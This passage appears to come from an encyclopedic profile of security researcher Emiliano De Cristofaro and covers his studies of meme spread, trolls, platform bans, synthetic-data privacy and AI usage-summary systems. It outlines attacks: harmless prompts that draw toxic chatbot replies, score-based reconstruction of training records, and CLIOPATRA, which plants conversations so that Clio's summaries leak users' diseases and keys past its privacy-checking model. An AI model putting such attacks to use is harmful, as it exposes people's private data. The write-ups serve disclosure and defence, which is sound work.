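|---|---|---|
| /pol/ | 1,574,045 | 4.4 |
| Twitter | 865,885 | 5.0 |
| Reddit without The_Donald | 581,803 | 12.3 |
| The_Donald | 81,924 | 46.1 |
| Gab | 44,918 | 9.1 |

/pol/ was the largest outside source of these memes for Reddit, The_Donald and Gab, while Reddit was the largest for Twitter. But /pol/ ranked so high because its users posted so many memes, most of which did not spread to other sites. The_Donald was by far the most efficient at spreading memes. Multiplying the two columns gives about 69,000 posts elsewhere for /pol/ and 72,000 for Reddit, so /pol/ was not clearly the largest source overall. Its racist memes spread least efficiently, with 1.1 posts elsewhere per 100, compared with 7.7 for its political memes.

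Zannettou and colleagues wrote that the model let them assess causality, which is too strong. They observed when a meme appeared but not where anyone had seen it. If a meme starts on Facebook, which they did not cover, and reaches /pol/ an hour before Twitter, the model may attribute the Twitter posts to /pol/. Their Twitter data was also a 1% sample, so they would usually have missed a meme's first tweet. Because they built the clusters only from fringe communities, they left out memes that never appeared there, as they acknowledged. The numbers are best read as estimates of which communities tend to post the same memes first.

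Later work suggests that fringe communities matter less to memes in general. Morina and Bernstein (2022), in *A Web-Scale Analysis of the Community Origins of Image Memes*, followed 906,481 meme images across the public web for a month. Memes that originated in the 10% of communities most central to the web's network of links accounted for 62% of all spread between communities. The two results are compatible because Morina and Bernstein looked at where new memes of every kind first appeared, and a fringe forum can matter a great deal for political memes but very little for others.

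### Russian trolls

The team also used the Hawkes model to study state propaganda. In late 2017 the US Congress released a list of 2,700 Twitter accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm". In *Disinformation Warfare*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) compared 27,000 tweets from about 1,000 of these accounts with tweets from 1,000 random users. Many of the trolls posed as news outlets, and some deleted their old tweets and took on a new identity. The trolls had little effect on which news links spread on Twitter, Reddit and /pol/, except for links to RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The paper won the best paper award at the CyberSafety workshop in 2019.

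The finding that Russian trolls had little influence did not hold up well. In *Who Let The Trolls Out?* (2018), most of the same team, without De Cristofaro, concluded that the trolls had been extremely influential in spreading links on Twitter. The earlier study used a 1% sample of tweets and found posts from fewer than half the listed accounts, so it could easily have missed much of their effect.

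### What happens after a ban

When a platform bans a community, its members may move to a site with laxer rules or set up their own. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities that left Reddit for their own websites. Members of r/Incels, a forum for men who blame their looks for their lack of a partner, moved when Reddit banned it in November 2017. The_Donald's members moved after Reddit stopped most of them from posting in February 2020. The researchers compared more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

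The_Donald shrank from 80,000 active users to 38,500 and Incels from 18,100 to 2,300, and newcomers became rarer in both communities. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested for a sudden change at the date of the move and found a significant drop in posts. Over the full 120 days, however, Incel posts rose from about 358,000 to 411,000, because the few users who moved posted far more per person. Most of them had already been very active on Reddit.

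The_Donald's users also became more toxic, according to Perspective, Google's software for scoring abusive language. Their posts became more hostile toward opponents such as Democrats and used "they" and "we" more, which the researchers took as a sign of stronger group identity. Among Incels, most such changes were not statistically significant. A ban may therefore leave a community smaller but more extreme. The evidence that it becomes more extreme comes only from The_Donald, whose move coincided with the start of the pandemic, so the ban may not have been the only cause. The study received an honourable mention at CSCW, a conference on online collaboration, in 2021.

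### Toxic chatbots

*Why So Toxic?* (2022) applied the same tools to chatbots. Wai Man Si, Yang Zhang, De Cristofaro and others fed existing collections of online text to two publicly available chatbots and scored the prompts and replies with Perspective. They were most interested in harmless prompts that drew toxic replies, because a filter on what users type would not catch them. They found such prompts and showed that someone could use them to provoke toxic replies deliberately. The two chatbots predate ChatGPT, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The paper received an honourable mention at CCS, a leading security conference, and was a finalist in a European research competition in 2023.

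That April, De Cristofaro, Blackburn and Satrio Yudhoatmojo won the best paper award at the Web Science conference for a study of how people on Reddit and /pol/ use scientific preprints.

### The cost to researchers

People who study hostile communities can become their targets. De Cristofaro, Stringhini and Blackburn, with Periwinkle Doerfler, Andrea Forte and Damon McCoy, interviewed researchers about this for *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021). They knew of advice and essays on online harassment of academics, but no earlier empirical study of its effect on research communities. Some researchers respond by censoring themselves or keeping out of public view. Senior academics can often do without visibility, but the team warned that such choices also affect what research gets done. One gender studies professor wanted universities to discuss the risk before harassment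 starts. The study received an Impact Recognition Award at CSCW in 2021.

According to Binghamton University, a 4chan user had called Blackburn "a Hamas recruiter", and he had received several threats, though nothing came of them. Blackburn encourages his students to talk openly about the strain of reading such material, because they have to look at it to study it, but looking too long does harm. He said he had "certainly had failures along the way" in finding the balance.

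## UC Riverside, 2023–2026: synthetic data, generative AI and AI assistants

De Cristofaro became a professor of computer science at UC Riverside in July 2023. That September he started the Security and Privacy Advanced Research Lab (SPA Lab), which spans Riverside and UCL. Besides Ganev and Annamalai in London, SPA Lab lists three current students at Riverside: Md. Olid Hasan Bhuiyan (started September 2024), Maya Treves (January 2025) and Hyosang Ahn (September 2026). De Cristofaro's March 2026 CV also lists Rohith Krishna Papani and Alexander Hickerson (co-advised by Michalis Faloutsos), but neither is on the lab's newer list.

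He is a co-investigator on an $8 million US Department of Defense project on secure systems built from varied components, by far the largest of his Riverside grants. Google gave $50,000 for research on detecting scams on a user's own device. Cisco gave $50,000 for work on sharing threat data privately, which he had also studied at PARC.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, made De Cristofaro a Distinguished Member for "contributions to privacy-enhancing technologies and internet measurement." His CV lists him in the class of 2025. His homepage gives only the year he received the title, 2025, which could also mean an earlier class announced that year.

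### Synthetic data

Much of De Cristofaro's recent work, most of it with Ganev, is about synthetic data, the artificial records that a model generates after learning from real ones. A hospital, for example, can train a model on its patients' records and share a table of invented patients with the same overall patterns. *Synthetic Data* (De Cristofaro, 2023) describes the main uses. Companies test software on synthetic data without touching customer records, share it between departments and train other models on it. Britain's National Health Service has piloted synthetic records of emergency-room visits.

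He doubted that synthetic data could be a general solution, because the people who most need protection are the unusual ones. A bank training a fraud detector needs synthetic data that preserves rare transactions, but privacy requires hiding them. The bank has to either preserve those transactions less faithfully or accept less privacy.

### Why resemblance is a poor test of privacy

Many vendors check privacy by measuring how closely synthetic records resemble real ones. A vendor splits the real data in half, trains the model on one half and holds back the other. It then measures the distance from each synthetic record and each held-back record to the nearest training record. The synthetic data pass if they are no closer to the training data than the held-back records are. Vendors use three versions of this test. One counts exact copies, another compares the distances, and a third divides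 each distance by the distance to the second-nearest record.

In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) found that all twelve vendors they examined used similarity tests or filters, and that five offered no differential privacy. One vendor, Mostly AI, described its synthetic data as "truly anonymous". The study won a Distinguished Paper Award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025.

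Ganev and De Cristofaro constructed datasets that pass all three tests and still expose people. The simplest is an exact copy of the held-back half of the real data. It passes because its distances to the training data are the same as the held-back half's, but releasing it would publish half of the vendor's real records. Another contains every outlier in the training data, shifted slightly, plus thousands of copies of one ordinary record. The distance tests use only the fifth percentile, and the copies make the outliers too small a share of the data to affect it.

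The scores also leak information, because the vendor computes them from the real data without adding noise. An attacker can score a synthetic dataset, add one person's record and score it again. If the score for exact copies changes, that person was in the training data. This attack reached a perfect AUC of 1 in under a second. Three earlier membership inference attacks mostly stayed below 0.66 and took up to 124 hours.

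With more queries, an attacker can recover whole records without knowing anything about the people in them. The attacker generates synthetic data, looks for sparse regions where outliers are likely to be, and uses the scores to work out how far each candidate is from the nearest real record. If a candidate matches a real person in everything but age, for example, the attacker can recover the full record by trying other ages until the distance falls to zero.

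Ganev and De Cristofaro ran this attack against five kinds of generative model. The ranges below run from the most resistant model to the most vulnerable.

| Dataset | Columns | Outliers | Recovered from generated records alone | Recovered after correcting near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Small | 6 | 192 | 96–100% | Not needed |
| Adult | 14 | 116 | 0–44% | 78–95% |
| Census | 41 | 193 | 15–84% | 82–99% |
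| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 65 | 488 | 0% | 80–99% |

The MNIST figures include recovered images with one wrong pixel. To check that the leak came from the scores rather than the models, the two researchers also attacked a "model" that picks the value in each column at random. They still recovered about 79% of the training records in Adult Small. For the same reason, training the model with differential privacy did not help while the scores remained exact. Even at ε = 0.1, a very strict setting, the attack recovered more than 95% of the outliers in Adult Small.

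The practical risk depends on how often an attacker can request scores. With a single query, the attack found 8–17% of the outliers in Adult Small, and most of its guesses were wrong. It found none in the other datasets. The realistic attacker is therefore someone who can use the vendor's software but isn't allowed to see the real data, such as an employee of the client, rather than a stranger who downloads one published file.

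Vendors could limit queries, hide the scores or add noise to them. Ganev and De Cristofaro objected that each measure would undermine the unlimited data and visible proof of safety that vendors sell. They also noted that many clients run the software on their own computers, where the vendor cannot count queries. These are good reasons to expect the weakness to persist, but a vendor could block most of this attack by releasing one dataset and no scores.

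### What vendors and other researchers answered

Ganev and De Cristofaro sent their findings to the two main companies that relied on similarity tests and gave them 90 days to respond. By their account, one company stopped offering its privacy filters alongside differentially private training. The other added differential privacy, kept its similarity tests and changed its marketing. The paper discloses that Ganev was then working for Hazy, one of the twelve vendors.

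Other specialists also distrust similarity tests. On the blog *Ted is writing things*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines points out that a method can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, with the same data. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), an expert panel discouraged similarity metrics because these metrics don't measure whether anyone can be identified. But the panel also considered differential privacy, De Cristofaro's preferred remedy, hard to interpret unless ε is close to zero, which is a problem because useful synthetic data often needs a larger ε.

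Privacy auditing tests a differentially private system by attacking it and measuring how much it leaks. Desfontaines explains that differential privacy gives an upper bound on the risk and auditing gives a lower bound, so a measured leak above the promised limit reveals a mistake in the system. De Cristofaro's CV lists five papers since 2024 with "auditing" in the title, all written with Annamalai.

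### Judging the model instead of the dataset

In January 2026, Ganev and De Cristofaro published *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, which examines these claims under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main data protection law in the EU and UK. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a company that can call its synthetic data anonymous avoids most of the law's duties. Such claims usually concern a single dataset, but vendors now let clients query the model and generate as many datasets as they like, and a record missing from the first dataset may appear in a later one. Ganev and De Cristofaro concluded that an assessment should cover everything an attacker could extract from the model.

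Regulators ask whether someone could single out a person, link records about them or infer something new about them. The two researchers matched each risk to an attack that a company can run. To test for singling out, the company compares how the system behaves with and without one person's record. To test for linking, it uses membership inference, and to test for inference, it tries to predict a missing attribute from the others. Reconstructing a full record is relevant to all three risks. The researchers acknowledge that the matches are loose. Membership inference, for example, does not test whether someone could connect a synthetic record to an outside database.

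They concluded that synthetic data alone is not anonymous and that similarity tests do not make it anonymous, but that differential privacy can if the developer applies it properly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has taken a different view of the first point, arguing that synthesis makes attacks "virtually impossible" because the original records are no longer there. The attacks on trained models are strong evidence against that view.

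The claim about differential privacy is harder to apply because Ganev and De Cristofaro don't specify a value of ε or a rate of successful attacks at which data becomes anonymous. They report that real deployments tend to use values of ε between 1 and 20, and at the upper end of that range the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. The added noise distorts data about minorities and outliers most. They say existing methods may not give acceptable results for highly sensitive data, such as genomes, when ε is low enough to be safe.

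### Clio and CLIOPATRA

De Cristofaro has since made a similar case against systems that summarise what people discuss with AI assistants. Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, built one called Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in four main steps:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, with instructions to leave out personal details.
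2. Software groups similar descriptions and drops groups with too few conversations or users.
3. A larger model writes a title and a short summary for each group.
4. Another model rates the summaries for privacy, and the system removes those that fail.

Anthropic's researchers found no private data in the summaries when they audited 5,000 conversations for *Clio* (2024). In the help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic says its testing confirmed that the results contain "no identifiable private information".

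In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Peter Kairouz (Google Research) tested what happens when an attacker adds conversations to the data that such a system analyses. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their disease from the published summaries. The team attacked a local copy of Anthropic's system rather than the live one. They ran it on 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection, and added medical chats that a language model had written about invented patients. The study first appeared in March 2026, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it for that year's meeting.

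When the copy ran on Qwen, a family of openly available models, the attack recovered the disease from up to 65% of the 100 target chats, and its answers were almost never wrong. When the copy used Claude models, as Anthropic's system does, the attack gave an answer for 17% of the chats, and every answer was correct. Guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone would have been right about 24% of the time on the same chats.

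Larger collections were harder to attack. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of exposed chats fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure is two chats out of 100, so it is a rough estimate. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few certain disclosures are a serious breach, which is the usual standard in privacy research. But an average user's risk would be far lower than the headline figure.

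The team ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 summaries from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. More than half received the best possible rating. The checking model's explanations were that the summaries contained no names or locations and that age and gender are common facts, but the attacker had used facts like age and gender to find the right person.

Annamalai and colleagues say that Anthropic's own paper claims to protect age, gender and diseases, in reply to the possible objection that a disease without a name is not identifiable information. They also recovered secret software keys from 56 of 100 invented coding chats, although those chats explicitly asked for the keys to appear unchanged.

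Differential privacy offered better protection. Against Urania, a differentially private system of the same kind, only 15–51% of the attacker's answers were correct at ε = 25, depending on the models, but at ε = 50 all the answers were still correct with Qwen. Urania's summaries also cover the conversations' topics less well. The team thought that systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google might have similar weaknesses, but did not attack them.

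### Anthropic's response

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publication. They say the company questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk, and described defences it was exploring, including better filtering and restricted access.

Anthropic then let outside researchers use the system. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only summaries and totals, which Anthropic also published in August 2026.

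Before publication, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the summaries. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), they could not identify anyone, but they linked one summary to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to require more users per group in future studies.

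In the appendix, Anthropic also says that planting conversations is possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". The company announces the sampling period only after a study ends, so an attacker would not know when to act. The planted conversations would have to be selected in the random sample, and the resulting summary would have to get past automated checks and Anthropic's staff, who read every summary before release.

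Annamalai and colleagues replied in the NeurIPS version of their paper that the audit does not rule out their attack, because outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and published summaries give them a reason to try it. They argue that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to plant many conversations, possibly millions, and they cite a report that malicious users already do this routinely. They also built a version of the attack whose summaries look harmless to a human reader.

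The audit and the attack do not contradict each other, because the Imperial team examined finished summaries and CLIOPATRA interferes with the data before it is summarized. Anthropic has a strong point about sampling, since the target's chat was always in the data in the experiments, whereas a real attacker cannot choose whose conversations Anthropic samples. But no outside test has yet measured how well the live system withstands planted conversations.

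### AI-generated images on /pol/

De Cristofaro also returned to 4chan's politics board, /pol/, which he had studied with the iDRAMA Lab. In *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, he and Parth Gaba, then at Valley Christian High School, examined 900 images from April to July 2024 and identified 66 unique AI-generated ones (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2025). The abstract describes all the images as coming from /pol/ threads labelled "memetic warfare general", where users make and share propaganda. According to the methods section, however, more than 800 came from a Twitter account that reposts 4chan material and only about 100 from the threads.

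Recognisable people appeared in 69.7% of the 66 images and the cartoon frog Pepe in 19.7%. Racist and antisemitic content each appeared in 28.8%, and Nazi imagery in 9.1% (six images). An image could belong to several categories.

The study shows that people use image generators this way, but not how common the practice is, because it drew its images from threads about propaganda. The researchers would have needed a random sample from the whole board to estimate how much of /pol/'s imagery is AI-generated, or how much of that is hateful. An estimate for image generators in general would require a sample of what all their users make. The detection software may also have missed some AI images or flagged real ones.

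Gaba and De Cristofaro recommended that developers get better at detecting coded extremist language and symbols, recognise attempts to produce offensive content, and screen generated images as well as filter requests. They also suggested that lawmakers consider mandatory safety evaluations before powerful generative models are released, disclosure of AI-generated content and clearer accountability for platforms, while avoiding rules that stifle innovation. The images do not show which tools made them, so the study offers little evidence about which safeguards failed.

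### Public positions on AI

In March 2025 De Cristofaro helped organise a week-long seminar on AI and "privacy washing" at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Privacy washing means using privacy technology to appear compliant while leaving the real risks in place. The seminar's title included a call for a framework for evaluating such technology.

He and Ganev argued in their papers that buyers bear part of the responsibility and should learn how synthetic data works and demand stricter evaluation. He, Annamalai and Kairouz argued that audits are most informative when auditors assume a stronger attacker than seems practical today. He takes no position on AI alignment or catastrophic risk in his papers on synthetic data, Clio and /pol/.
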